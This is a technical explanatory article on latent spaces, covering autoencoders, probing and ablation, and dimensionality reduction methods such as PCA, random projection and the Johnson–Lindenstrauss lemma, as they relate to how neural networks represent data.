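# What latent spaces represent, and how far dimensionality reduction explains neural networks

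## What is a latent space?

A latent space is the vector space in which a chosen layer of a neural network represents the network's inputs. A neural network turns an input (an image, a sentence, a recording) into an output through a chain of arithmetic steps. Each intermediate step produces a list of numbers that is called "latent", meaning hidden, because it appears in neither the input nor the output. The list is a vector, which marks a point in the space of all possible lists of the same length.

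In some neural networks, a latent space is very well described as a compressed map of the data. The network drops unimportant detail, keeps a few numbers that matter and puts similar things near each other. This idea comes from dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that replace long lists of numbers with shorter ones. Introductions often describe latent spaces this way, but the description is at best partly true of other networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots. Some of the confusion comes from the term "latent space", which covers two rather different things.

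### How a layer produces a point

A typical layer works in two steps. It first applies a linear map, which multiplies the input vector x by a matrix of weights W (numbers that training adjusts) and adds a constant vector b. It then applies a nonlinearity σ to each resulting number separately. In one line:

h = σ(Wx + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result h is the layer's activation for that input. If the layer has 32 outputs, h is a point in a 32-dimensional space. Without the nonlinearity σ, a hundred layers could compute only what a single linear layer can, because applying one linear map after another is equivalent to applying a single linear map.

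Each row w of the matrix yields one output number, the dot product of w and the input x, which is calculated by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding up the products. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the dot product measures how far x extends along it (exactly how far, if w has length 1). The result is large and positive when x points the same way as w, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point opposite ways. A layer with 32 rows therefore measures the same input along 32 directions.

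A staircase lamp has two switches and is lit when both point the same way. If +1 stands for up and −1 for down, (1, −1) means that the upstairs switch is up and the downstairs switch is down. Suppose a layer has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with b set to zero. When both switches are up, the readings are 2 and −2, and ReLU turns them into (2, 0). When both are down, the output is (0, 2), and when they differ, it is (0, 0). The two outputs add up to 2 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, and no single dot product with the original pair could produce these values. But because both mixed settings give the same output, no later layer can recover which switch was up.

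### Two uses of the term

The older picture of a latent space comes from the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a short vector called the code, and a decoder produces an approximation of the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and the decoder's output. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck, and the autoencoder's latent space is the space of codes.

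A tutorial from Keras, a software library for building neural networks, gives a standard example. The inputs are grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The encoder reduces these to 32 numbers, a factor of 24.5, and the decoder expands them back to 784. The rebuilt digits are recognisable but have visibly lost detail. The compression is also specific to the training data. According to the tutorial, an autoencoder trained on faces would do a poor job of compressing pictures of trees.

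The code's narrowness matters here because a network with a code as wide as the image could copy the 784 numbers straight through, achieve a perfect score and learn nothing about digits. A wide code needs some other restriction, such as a penalty that keeps most of its entries near zero for any one input.

The second use is much broader and covers the activations of any hidden layer in any network. In *Embeddings, Latent Space, and Representations*, Raschka describes latent vectors as intermediate representations of the input. He reserves "embedding" for vectors that place similar items close together, but concedes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Similar items are often close together in a latent space too, but he does not require them to be, and he does not require an embedding to be smaller than the input.

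Language models show why size can't be part of the definition. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and start by looking up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers in the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and 16,384 numbers in the largest. A width of 4,096 is common. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) lists it for the 7-billion-parameter models from Mistral and the first two generations of Llama, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports it for the smaller of its two models, which also has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

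Embedding a token shortens its vector from 128,000 coordinates to 4,096, a factor of 31, but does not compress the information in it. The longer vector is a one-hot encoding, a textbook way to represent a token, with one coordinate per vocabulary entry, a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. It records only which of the 128,000 tokens was chosen, and 17 bits are enough to record that. The model replaces it with 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The lookup loses no information as long as no two tokens share a vector.

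The model needs the room for what comes next. In a transformer the vector at each token position runs through the whole network, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back through another linear map. There are two kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time, with a linear map, a nonlinearity and a second linear map. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of neural networks, write the sum out in full. Leaving aside a rescaling step, after two rounds of attention and MLP the vector is

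h₂ = h₀ + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the token's embedding and each other term is what that layer added.

Elhage and colleagues chose the name partly because many people also call these later vectors "embeddings", which suggests that the vector at the word "bank" is only about "bank". They think it often holds information about other tokens as well. A latent space of this kind is therefore more like a workspace than a summary of one token. If "the river" came just before "bank", for example, it would be useful for the model to store that information in the vector at "bank".

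Some latent spaces inside the same model are wider still. The MLPs in the smallest Llama 3 have an internal width of 14,336, three and a half times that of the residual stream around them. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a bottleneck in a looser sense, because many thousands of internal units in each layer have to pass information through a few thousand dimensions. This crowding may force compression, a possibility that leads to the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. An autoencoder's bottleneck is different because a designer made the code narrower than the input so that the network would have to discard something.

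### The manifold hypothesis

Thirty-two numbers can come close to describing a picture of 784 pixels. The usual explanation is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of possible data.

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a mug on a turntable at every angle, under constant lighting, and each photograph is a 28-by-28-pixel grey image. Each photograph is then a point in a 784-dimensional space. Only the turntable's angle varies, and a small turn changes the picture only slightly, so the photographs trace out a curve that closes into a loop after a full rotation. If the mug also tilts, the photographs form a surface. Curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues are manifolds, which are shapes that look flat if you examine a small enough patch.

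Almost all of the remaining space contains no pictures of mugs, and a random point in it looks like television static. The midpoint between two photographs is usually off the curve too. Averaging a view with the handle on the left and a view with the handle on the right gives a double exposure with two faint handles, which no single turn of the table produces. Because the curve bends, flat methods of dimensionality reduction, such as principal component analysis (PCA), may need many dimensions to represent pictures that vary in only one independent way.

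The hypothesis is an approximate claim about data. Camera noise changes each pixel independently, so real photographs lie near the loop but seldom exactly on it. The hypothesis also doesn't determine how wide a network's layers will be. A network can represent the mug's loop in a layer with 4,096 coordinates, and the loop will still be a one-dimensional curve. The number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension, and the number of independent ways to move within the set of points is called the intrinsic dimension. Informal discussions of latent spaces often confuse the two.

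### What it means to represent something

Knowing the size and shape of a latent space still leaves open what the points in it record. Researchers use three words for this.

A feature is a property of the input whose value the activation encodes, such as whether the text is in French or whether the mug's handle faces left. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a geometric structure in the activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the model's behaviour. The looser definition is the safer starting point because it doesn't assume a causal effect, which experiments have to test.

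A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a typical case. Researchers take a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another and freeze its weights. They collect the vectors it computes for a set of sentences, then train a separate classifier to tell from each vector whether the main verb is in the past or the present tense. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about tense. Most probes are linear, which means they take one dot product, add a constant and check whether the result is above zero.

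An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see how the output changes. A researcher can delete the part that lies along some direction (an ablation), push the activation further along that direction, or swap in an activation from elsewhere. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a swap in a small language model as it reasons in writing towards an answer. When the model was about to mention candidate answer B, the experimenters replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from a point where it was about to mention another candidate. In 397 such swaps, the other candidate came next with an average probability of 0.70, and B with 0.28. The experimenters call this work exploratory. It shows that something in the vector affects which candidate the model mentions next, but swapping the whole vector can't show which part is responsible.

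The phrase "the layer represents X" can mean that information about X is present, that a simple function can extract it, or that the network uses it. The information is present if some function, however complicated, recovers X from the activation. The second meaning is stricter because that function must also be simple. *DirectProbe* (2021) notes that one representation may give its best accuracy with a linear classifier while another needs a nonlinear one. Whether the network uses the information depends on what later layers do with it.

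The example of the staircase switches is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a layer's activation holds the two switch positions, h = (upstairs, downstairs), and the rest of the network outputs the first number and ignores the second.

| Property | Present? | Can a linear probe read it? | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs switch is up | yes | yes | yes |
| Downstairs switch is up | yes | yes | no |
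| Lamp is lit | yes | no | no |

A probe reads the downstairs switch perfectly, but flipping that number leaves the output unchanged. The two switch positions determine whether the lamp is lit, so that information is present, but no linear probe can recover it fully. The lamp is lit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and dark at the other two settings. Each pair sums to zero, so any linear score has the same average over the lit settings as over the dark ones. The score therefore can't be above zero for both lit settings and below zero for both dark ones, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four right.

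If we replace the rest of the network with the two-row layer from earlier and let the output be the sum of its two numbers, the output depends only on the lamp. The network then uses a property that no linear probe can find in h. One layer later, a linear probe can easily read that property, but no probe can recover which switch was raised in the mixed settings. A network can use a property only if it is present, but the three claims can't be ordered so that each one implies all those before it.

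The same gaps arise in real networks. The lamp example shows why low probe accuracy is weak evidence that a property is absent, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that it is often read that way. The same review notes the opposite risk, that a more powerful probe may compute a feature that the network never uses. In the lamp example, a probe with a hidden layer would do the computation that the original network left undone. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* calls decodability "a property of a reader", which here means that it depends on the probe.

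Linear probes have recovered many kinds of information from language models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists several, including grammatical structure, the truth of statements, and the correct answer in cases where the model's own output was wrong. So the residual stream contains more information than the next word reveals, but it is less clear what the model does with the rest. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that process strings of nested brackets. Linear probes recover how deeply nested each position is, even on strings unlike those in training, but deleting the directions the probes use has almost no effect on behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) finds much the same in a network that solves Sudoku grids and mazes. Deleting the probes' directions had about as little effect as deleting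 random ones, while interventions on the whole state had a much larger effect.

The features a probe relies on can partly overlap with those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, into component features. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The probe relied on some features that the model uses and many that it doesn't, and the probe's weights alone were not enough to tell them apart.

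Ablations can also fail to detect a property, because a network may hold it in more than one place, and deleting one copy then changes little. Barez and colleagues give a related warning about refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining harmful requests. Experimenters can switch refusal on or off with a single direction in the residual stream, but that does not prove that the model represents refusal only there, or that the direction captures the whole representation.

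## What does a projection keep, and what does it lose?

A projection is a linear map that flattens vectors onto a lower-dimensional subspace, like an object's shadow on a wall. It is the simplest form of dimensionality reduction, and we can use linear algebra to work out exactly what it loses. The same analysis applies to the linear step in every layer of a neural network.

### The null space

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and v is a vector that W sends to zero. Then

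W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx

so x and x + v produce the same output, and no later step can tell them apart. The reverse also holds. If two inputs x and y produce the same output, then W(x − y) = 0. The vectors that W sends to zero form its null space, and W merges two inputs only when their difference lies there. Adding a constant vector b afterwards changes nothing.

The rank of W is the number of dimensions its outputs span. The rank plus the dimension of the null space equals the number of input coordinates. A linear map from 784 pixels to 32 numbers has a rank of at most 32, so its null space has at least 752 dimensions. A map from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 can have rank 4,096, in which case its null space contains only the zero vector and the map loses no information.

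A layer's rank can be smaller than its number of outputs. The staircase-lamp layer has two inputs and two outputs, but its rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on one line, so its rank is 1 and its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1). The two mixed settings of the switches differ by (2, −2), which is in the null space, so the layer gives them the same outputs. ReLU plays no part in this loss, because if the first output is s before ReLU, the second is −s, and subtracting the second from the first after ReLU gives s back.

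A large null space can also be harmless. A language model's embedding lookup is a linear map from about 128,000 coordinates to, say, 4,096, so its null space has at least about 124,000 dimensions. The map can still keep every token distinct. It merges many weighted mixtures of tokens, but no text contains such a mixture. The same is true of the two switches if a map computes 2 × upstairs + downstairs. Its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −2), but no two settings differ by such a multiple, so a single number (3, 1, −1 or −3) is enough to identify each setting.

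Some maps shrink a direction so much that it is almost lost. A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged has full rank, so exact arithmetic can undo it, but a little noise or rounding in the output will obscure that coordinate. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches or shrinks each of a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the directions with a singular value of zero span the null space.

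### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a recipe for choosing which directions to give up, given a set of data. It starts by subtracting the average from every data point. It then forms the covariance matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the average, over the data, of coordinate i times coordinate j. The diagonal entries are the variances of the single coordinates. For any direction u of length 1, the variance of the data along u is

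average of (u · x)² = uᵀCu

An eigenvector of C is a vector v that C only rescales, so that Cv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, and the variance along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no direction has more variance than the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. To reduce data to k dimensions, PCA keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and projects the data onto the subspace they span.

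If points have two independent coordinates, both averaging zero, with variances 9 and 1, their covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and its eigenvectors are the two axes. Keeping only the first coordinate retains 90% of the total variance of 10. It replaces the second coordinate with its average of zero, so the mean squared error is that coordinate's variance, 1. Keeping only the second coordinate would retain 10% and leave an error of 9, and projecting onto the line halfway between the axes would retain 50% and leave an error of 5.

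The eigenvectors are more useful when the coordinates are correlated. If we rotate this cloud of points by 45 degrees, both coordinates have variance 5, so their variances give no reason to keep one over the other. The covariance matrix now has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, but its eigenvalues are still 9 and 1, and the first eigenvector points along the cloud's long axis.

In each case the variance retained and the squared error add up to 10. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the part of a point that a projection keeps is at right angles to the part it drops. The projection that retains the most variance therefore has the smallest squared error. *Random Projections of Smooth Manifolds* (Baraniuk and Wakin, 2006) describes PCA as the way to find the best K-dimensional subspace for approximating a class of signals.

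A 1936 theorem by Carl Eckart and Gale Young strengthens this result. If the centred data points are the rows of a matrix X, keeping the k largest singular values of X and setting the others to zero gives the closest matrix to X of rank k or less, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. This closest matrix is the PCA reconstruction, since each squared singular value is the number of points times an eigenvalue of C.

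The theorem also limits other methods. If an encoder turns each centred point into k numbers and a linear decoder rebuilds the point from them, the rebuilt points form a matrix of rank k or less, however complicated the encoder is. Their squared error therefore can't be lower than PCA's. A linear autoencoder can at best match PCA, and an autoencoder needs a nonlinear decoder to beat PCA on the data used for the fit.

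"Best" here means having the lowest average squared error, measured in the data's units. In the two-coordinate example, PCA retains 90% of the variance but maps (3, 1) and (3, −1) to the same point. If we record the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, its variance rises from 1 to 100, and PCA keeps that coordinate and drops the other, even though the objects haven't changed. A coordinate's variance also doesn't determine how much it matters to a network.

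### Random projection

PCA can distort the distances between particular pairs of points to improve the average. Another approach is to look for a map to k dimensions that nearly preserves the distance between every two points in a set. This works in high dimensions, and the projection can be random. Lecture notes from Dartmouth point out that this is counterintuitive, because flattening three dimensions to two, or two to one, ruins some distances.

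William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved this in 1984, as a lemma on the way to another theorem. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a version with explicit numbers. For any n points, any ε between 0 and 1, and any whole number

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

there is a map f into k dimensions such that every two of the points, u and v, satisfy

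(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

where ‖u − v‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance.

For 10,000 points and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 4 × 9.21 = 36.84 and the denominator is 0.005 − 0.00033 = 0.00467, which gives about 7,900 dimensions. Because ε applies to squared distances, the distances themselves change by about 5% at most. The formula doesn't include the original number of dimensions, so it gives the same result whether the points have a million coordinates or a billion.

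The proof projects the points onto a random k-dimensional subspace, which is equivalent to rotating them at random and keeping k of their d coordinates. The rotation spreads a vector's squared length randomly across all d coordinates, so the k that are kept contain a fraction k/d of it on average. Multiplying the projected vector by √(d/k) corrects for this shrinkage. The larger k is, the closer the fraction kept tends to be to the average. At k = 7,900, the typical error in a squared distance is at most about 1.6%, and the 10% allowance is there to cover the largest error among some 50 million pairs.

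Dasgupta and Gupta show that any one pair has a probability of at most 2/n² of breaking the limit. Adding this up over all pairs leaves at least a 1/n chance that a single draw works for all of them. For 10,000 points, the guaranteed chance is only 1 in 10,000, so their procedure draws new projections until one succeeds. In Baraniuk and Wakin's version, raising the 4 in the formula to 6 lifts the guaranteed chance above 9,999 in 10,000 but requires about 11,800 dimensions. Other proofs replace the random subspace with a matrix of random numbers, and even a matrix filled with +1 and −1 by coin flips works.

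The Python library scikit-learn includes a calculator for the same formula, scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, whose documentation lists these results:

| Number of points | Allowed change in squared distance | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 7,894 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9,868 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 11,841 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 663 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,112,658 |

Multiplying the number of points by ten adds only about 2,000 dimensions, but greater precision requires many more. The lemma doesn't help with small images at the 10% level, because 7,900 dimensions is ten times the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. A scikit-learn example shows the same problem with digit images of only 64 pixels, and contrasts them with a collection of newsgroup messages, where a random projection can reduce the 56,436 features of each text to 10,000.

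Allowing more distortion doesn't lower the lemma's dimension count to the size of a typical autoencoder's code either. The denominator never exceeds 1/6, so for 10,000 points the formula gives at least 221 dimensions, while the Keras autoencoder's code has only 32. If 32 numbers describe a digit well, the reason must be something about the digit images themselves.

No other map can do much better for every set of points. Larsen and Nelson (2016) prove in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that, over nearly the whole useful range of ε, some sets need a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/ε² under any map, linear or not. Jain (2026) notes in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* that n points always fit into n − 1 dimensions with every distance intact, just as any three points lie in a plane. For 10,000 points that means 9,999 dimensions, and allowing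 distances to change by up to 5% reduces that number by only about a fifth.

The lemma's guarantee covers only distances between the given points. The projection still has a null space (at least 46,436 dimensions for the newsgroup texts), so some other input could be projected to the same place as one of the given points. Each output number is a random mixture of all the original features, so it is unlikely to correspond to anything a person could name. If the original distances were uninformative, the new ones will be too.

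Token embeddings illustrate the last point. One-hot vectors are all the same distance apart, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "carburettor". With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the formula holds at an ε of about 0.16, so a suitable random projection would give each token its own vector and keep the distance between any two tokens within about 8% of the original. These vectors would also be nearly perpendicular to one another. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. The projection would be excellent by the lemma's standard, but it would not encode the fact that cats and dogs are both animals. If a trained model places the two words close together, it does so as a result of training.

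### Curves and surfaces survive better

The lemma holds for any arrangement of points, including the worst, but real data may lie near a manifold. For example, photographs of a mug on a turntable form a loop in 784 dimensions, and a loop is much easier to project than 10,000 unrelated points.

Keeping the photographs distinct takes very few dimensions. Whitney's embedding theorem implies that a smooth, bounded manifold of K dimensions fits into 2K + 1 dimensions without any two of its points merging. A counting argument shows where the number comes from. Projecting along a direction merges two points only if the straight line between them runs in that direction. Choosing two points on the manifold takes 2K numbers, K for each, so the lines between points have at most a 2K-dimensional family of directions. In a space of N dimensions, all possible directions form a family of N − 1 dimensions.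 As long as N − 1 is greater than 2K, almost every direction avoids all these lines, and we can flatten the space along it without merging anything. The process can continue, one dimension at a time, until N reaches 2K + 1. (The full theorem also rules out creases, by a similar count.)

For the mug's loop, K is 1, so almost any linear projection to three dimensions keeps its points distinct. Two dimensions may not be enough. The shadow of a tangled loop of string usually crosses itself, and at each crossing two different points of the string fall on the same point of the shadow.

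A projection that keeps points distinct can still place them very close together. Baraniuk and Wakin note that Whitney's theorem does not guarantee stability, which could complicate recovering the original signal in practice. If the line between two very different photographs is nearly parallel to a direction that the projection removes, their projections almost coincide, and a little camera noise makes them impossible to tell apart. The same problem arises for sparse vectors, which have N coordinates, at most K of them nonzero. A random projection to 2K dimensions keeps them all distinct, but keeping them well separated takes a number of dimensions proportional to K log(N/K).

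Baraniuk and Wakin's main theorem supplies the missing stability for manifolds. A random projection to M dimensions preserves the distances between all pairs of points on the manifold, up to a factor of 1 ± ε and an overall rescaling, with a probability of at least 1 − ρ, if M is of the order of

K · log(NVR / (τε)) · log(1/ρ) / ε²

Here V is the manifold's volume (for a loop, its length) and R describes how efficiently small patches cover it. The number τ is the radius of the thickest tube that can surround the manifold without overlapping itself, so it is small when the manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself. The result also holds for distances measured along the manifold.

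The number of dimensions needed for the manifold doesn't depend on the number of photographs. If we take a million pictures of the mug instead of 10,000, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula requires about 4,000 more dimensions, but the manifold's requirement doesn't change because it is still the same loop. The proof handles the manifold's infinitely many points by reducing them to a finite set. It places a fine grid of anchor points on the manifold, adds samples from the flat plane that touches the manifold at each anchor, and applies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to this finite collection. Because τ limits how sharply the manifold can bend, every other point is close enough to an anchor and its plane for the guarantee to cover it too. Ten thousand unrelated points have no such neighbours, so each pair adds to the chance that the projection distorts some distance too much.

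The theorem is more useful for showing how the required number of dimensions grows than for calculating that number. With the constants Baraniuk and Wakin give, their formula requires more than four million dimensions for a plain circle in the space of 784-pixel images at ε = 0.1. They expect the constants can be improved. The later *Random Projections for Manifold Learning*, by Hegde, Wakin and Baraniuk, shows that a small number of random projections is enough to estimate a manifold's intrinsic dimension accurately and to recover its structure. *Random projections of random manifolds* (2016) examines how the distortion depends on curvature and volume, and tests its formulas on simulated manifolds.

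A narrow layer might preserve its inputs well because it has enough dimensions to preserve any set of the same number of points, or because the inputs have few independent ways to vary.

### Later layers cannot add information

So far the maps have been linear. The data-processing inequality applies to any map, including a whole neural network, and concerns mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Levine defines it through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For an input X and an activation H,

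I(X; H) = average over h of KL( p(x | h) ‖ p(x) )

where p(x) gives the probabilities of the possible inputs before we see the activation and p(x | h) gives them afterwards. If the activation reveals nothing, the two agree and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose one layer computes H₁ from the input, and the next computes H₂ from H₁ alone. The inequality is

I(X; H₂) ≤ I(X; H₁)

The proof takes one line of bookkeeping. The information that both activations together give about X splits up in two ways:

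I(X; H₁) + I(X; H₂ | H₁) = I(X; H₂) + I(X; H₁ | H₂)

The second term on each side is the information about X that one activation adds once the other is known. The network computed H₂ from H₁, so H₂ adds nothing once H₁ is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The second term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; H₂) can't be larger than I(X; H₁).

In the staircase lamp example, if all four switch settings are equally likely, the pair of switch positions carries 2 bits of information about the setting. The two-row layer merges the mixed settings, so its output carries 1.5 bits, and the sum of its two numbers carries 1 bit. The layer discards half a bit that has nothing to do with the lamp and rearranges the rest. The information falls at each step, but the lamp's state becomes easier for a linear probe to read.

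A large part of what a classifier does is put information already in its input into a form that a simple function can extract. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information the network gets about that photograph, including whether it shows a cat, and no layer can add to it. The weights may contribute facts learned in training, such as what cats eat, but those facts don't reveal anything more about which photograph came in.

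In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together. The vector at one position can still gain information from one layer to the next, as when attention adds information about "the river" to the vector at "bank".

### Four meanings of "kept"

"The projection kept most of the data" could refer to variance, distances, distinctness or information. PCA maximises the variance kept, which is an average over the whole data set. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma limits how much the distance between each pair of points can change. Distinctness requires only that different inputs have different outputs, however close together those outputs are. Information measures how much the output narrows down the input.

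The four can come apart even with two switches and one output number. The table compares three ways of projecting the four equally likely settings onto a line, each scaled so that the direction has length 1:

| What the number measures | Variance kept | Worst change to a distance | Distinct values | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upstairs | 50% | shrinks to zero | 2 of 4 | 1 bit of 2 |
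| upstairs + downstairs | 50% | shrinks to zero | 3 of 4 | 1.5 bits of 2 |
| 2 × upstairs + downstairs | 50% | shrinks to 32% | 4 of 4 | 2 bits of 2 |

PCA cannot rank these projections, because the variance is the same in every direction. The last one keeps all the information, but only if its values are recorded precisely enough. They are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and rounding them to whole numbers merges the middle two, leaving 1.5 bits, as in the row above.

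## When does a neural network really perform dimensionality reduction?

For a few kinds of neural network, researchers have worked out, exactly or to a close approximation, which dimensionality reduction the network performs. The reduction depends on the loss, the number that training minimises. Two networks of the same width, trained on the same data, can discard quite different information if their losses differ.

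### Linear autoencoders

In an autoencoder without nonlinearities, the encoder is a matrix B that produces a code of p numbers, and the decoder is a matrix A. Training minimises the sum of ‖x − ABx‖² over the data. The Eckart–Young theorem implies that no choice of A and B can give a lower error than PCA with p components, but training might not find the best choice. The usual method, gradient descent, reduces the error in small steps and can stop where no small step reduces it further, even if a lower error is possible elsewhere.

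Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that a linear autoencoder's error has no local minima that aren't global, as long as the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix are distinct and positive. With p hidden units, the error levels off wherever the network projects the data onto the span of any p eigenvectors. At these points, the error equals the total variance minus the sum of the chosen eigenvectors' eigenvalues. Only the eigenvectors with the p largest eigenvalues give a minimum. Every other choice gives a saddle point, where the error still falls in some direction.

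In the earlier two-axis example, with variances 9 and 1, a one-number code that records only the variance-1 coordinate is at such a saddle point, and its average error is 9. Tilting the recorded direction by an angle t towards the long axis changes the error to 9 − 8 sin² t, so even a small tilt lowers it. As the tilt increases, the error falls steadily to 1, which it reaches when the code records only the long-axis coordinate.

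The minimum determines the product AB but not A and B individually. If C is any invertible p-by-p matrix, AC and C⁻¹B have the same product, so the output stays the same while the code changes. One autoencoder's code might be (x₁, x₂) and another's (x₁ + x₂, x₂), with a decoder that undoes the addition. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to arrive at a rather random-looking C, and thought this was the main reason earlier simulations hadn't revealed the link with PCA. The code gives a position in the PCA subspace, but its individual numbers need not be principal components.

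*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that adding a penalty on the squares of the weights removes part of this freedom. Without the penalty, doubling the encoder's weights and halving the decoder's leaves the loss unchanged. Adding it makes the principal directions appear as singular vectors of the decoder, although the code can still rotate.

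The loss on a new input depends only on how far that input lies from the subspace. In the two-axis example, the trained autoencoder reproduces (3, 0) perfectly and turns (0, 3) into (0, 0).

Adding more linear layers leaves the optimum largely unchanged. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with squared error every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, whatever the network's depth and widths. Depth does add a new kind of saddle point, where the error doesn't curve downwards in any direction. For example, with one weight per layer and a target of 1, the error of a two-layer network is (1 − ab)², which curves downwards in one direction at a = b = 0. The error of a three-layer network is (1 − abc)², which is flat to second order when all the weights are zero, so training near that point can be very slow.

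Nonlinearity changes which solution is optimal. Suppose we add the lamp to the two staircase switches as a third coordinate, with +1 for lit and −1 for dark. The possible points are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each coordinate has variance 1 and every covariance is zero, so PCA ranks all directions equally, and a linear autoencoder with a two-number code loses a third of the variance whichever plane it keeps. The lamp's value is the product of the two switches, a relationship that the covariance matrix doesn't capture but that a nonlinear decoder can use to rebuild all three coordinates from the switches.

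*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) studies data with a hidden direction that differs from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. A linear autoencoder learns the eigenvector and misses the hidden direction, which nonlinear autoencoders can learn.

A nonlinear autoencoder may end up close to PCA. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations form a ring, so that each feature correlates most with its neighbours. The linear version learned the leading principal components at every code size. A version with a ReLU after the decoder matched the linear one when the code had fewer than six numbers, and arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten numbers, it mostly replaced the circle with opposite pairs of features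 along shared directions, and the ReLU removed the negative signal that one member of a pair causes in the other. With 12 numbers, it gave each feature its own direction.

Prieto and colleagues also explain why a penalty on large weights favours the PCA-like solution. Projecting onto m dimensions takes a total squared weight of m, whereas storing d features with the help of the ReLU takes about d. The projection therefore incurs a much smaller penalty when the code has far fewer dimensions than there are features.

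### Variational autoencoders

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, in 2013. Its encoder assigns each input a small cloud in the latent space instead of a single point. For each latent coordinate it outputs the mean μ and variance s² of a Gaussian (a bell curve). The network draws a random code z from this cloud, and the decoder D rebuilds the input from z. Apart from a term that depends only on σ², the loss for an input x is

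average of ‖x − D(z)‖² / (2σ²) + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

where q(z | x) is the encoder's cloud and p(z) is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term penalises clouds that differ from p(z), and each latent coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The KL term for a latent coordinate is zero only when μ = 0 and s² = 1. If that holds for every input, the coordinate is noise and carries no information about the data. The KL term therefore penalizes using a coordinate, and σ² sets how much the coordinate must reduce reconstruction error to outweigh that penalty. σ² is called the decoder's noise variance because the model treats errors of about that size as random noise in the data.

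*Don't Blame the ELBO!* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best linear VAE is equivalent to probabilistic PCA, which describes data as a linear function of a few Gaussian latents plus noise with the same variance, σ², in every direction. If a direction of the data has variance λ, the matching column of the decoder has length √(λ − σ²). When λ is below σ², the square root isn't real, and the best column is zero.

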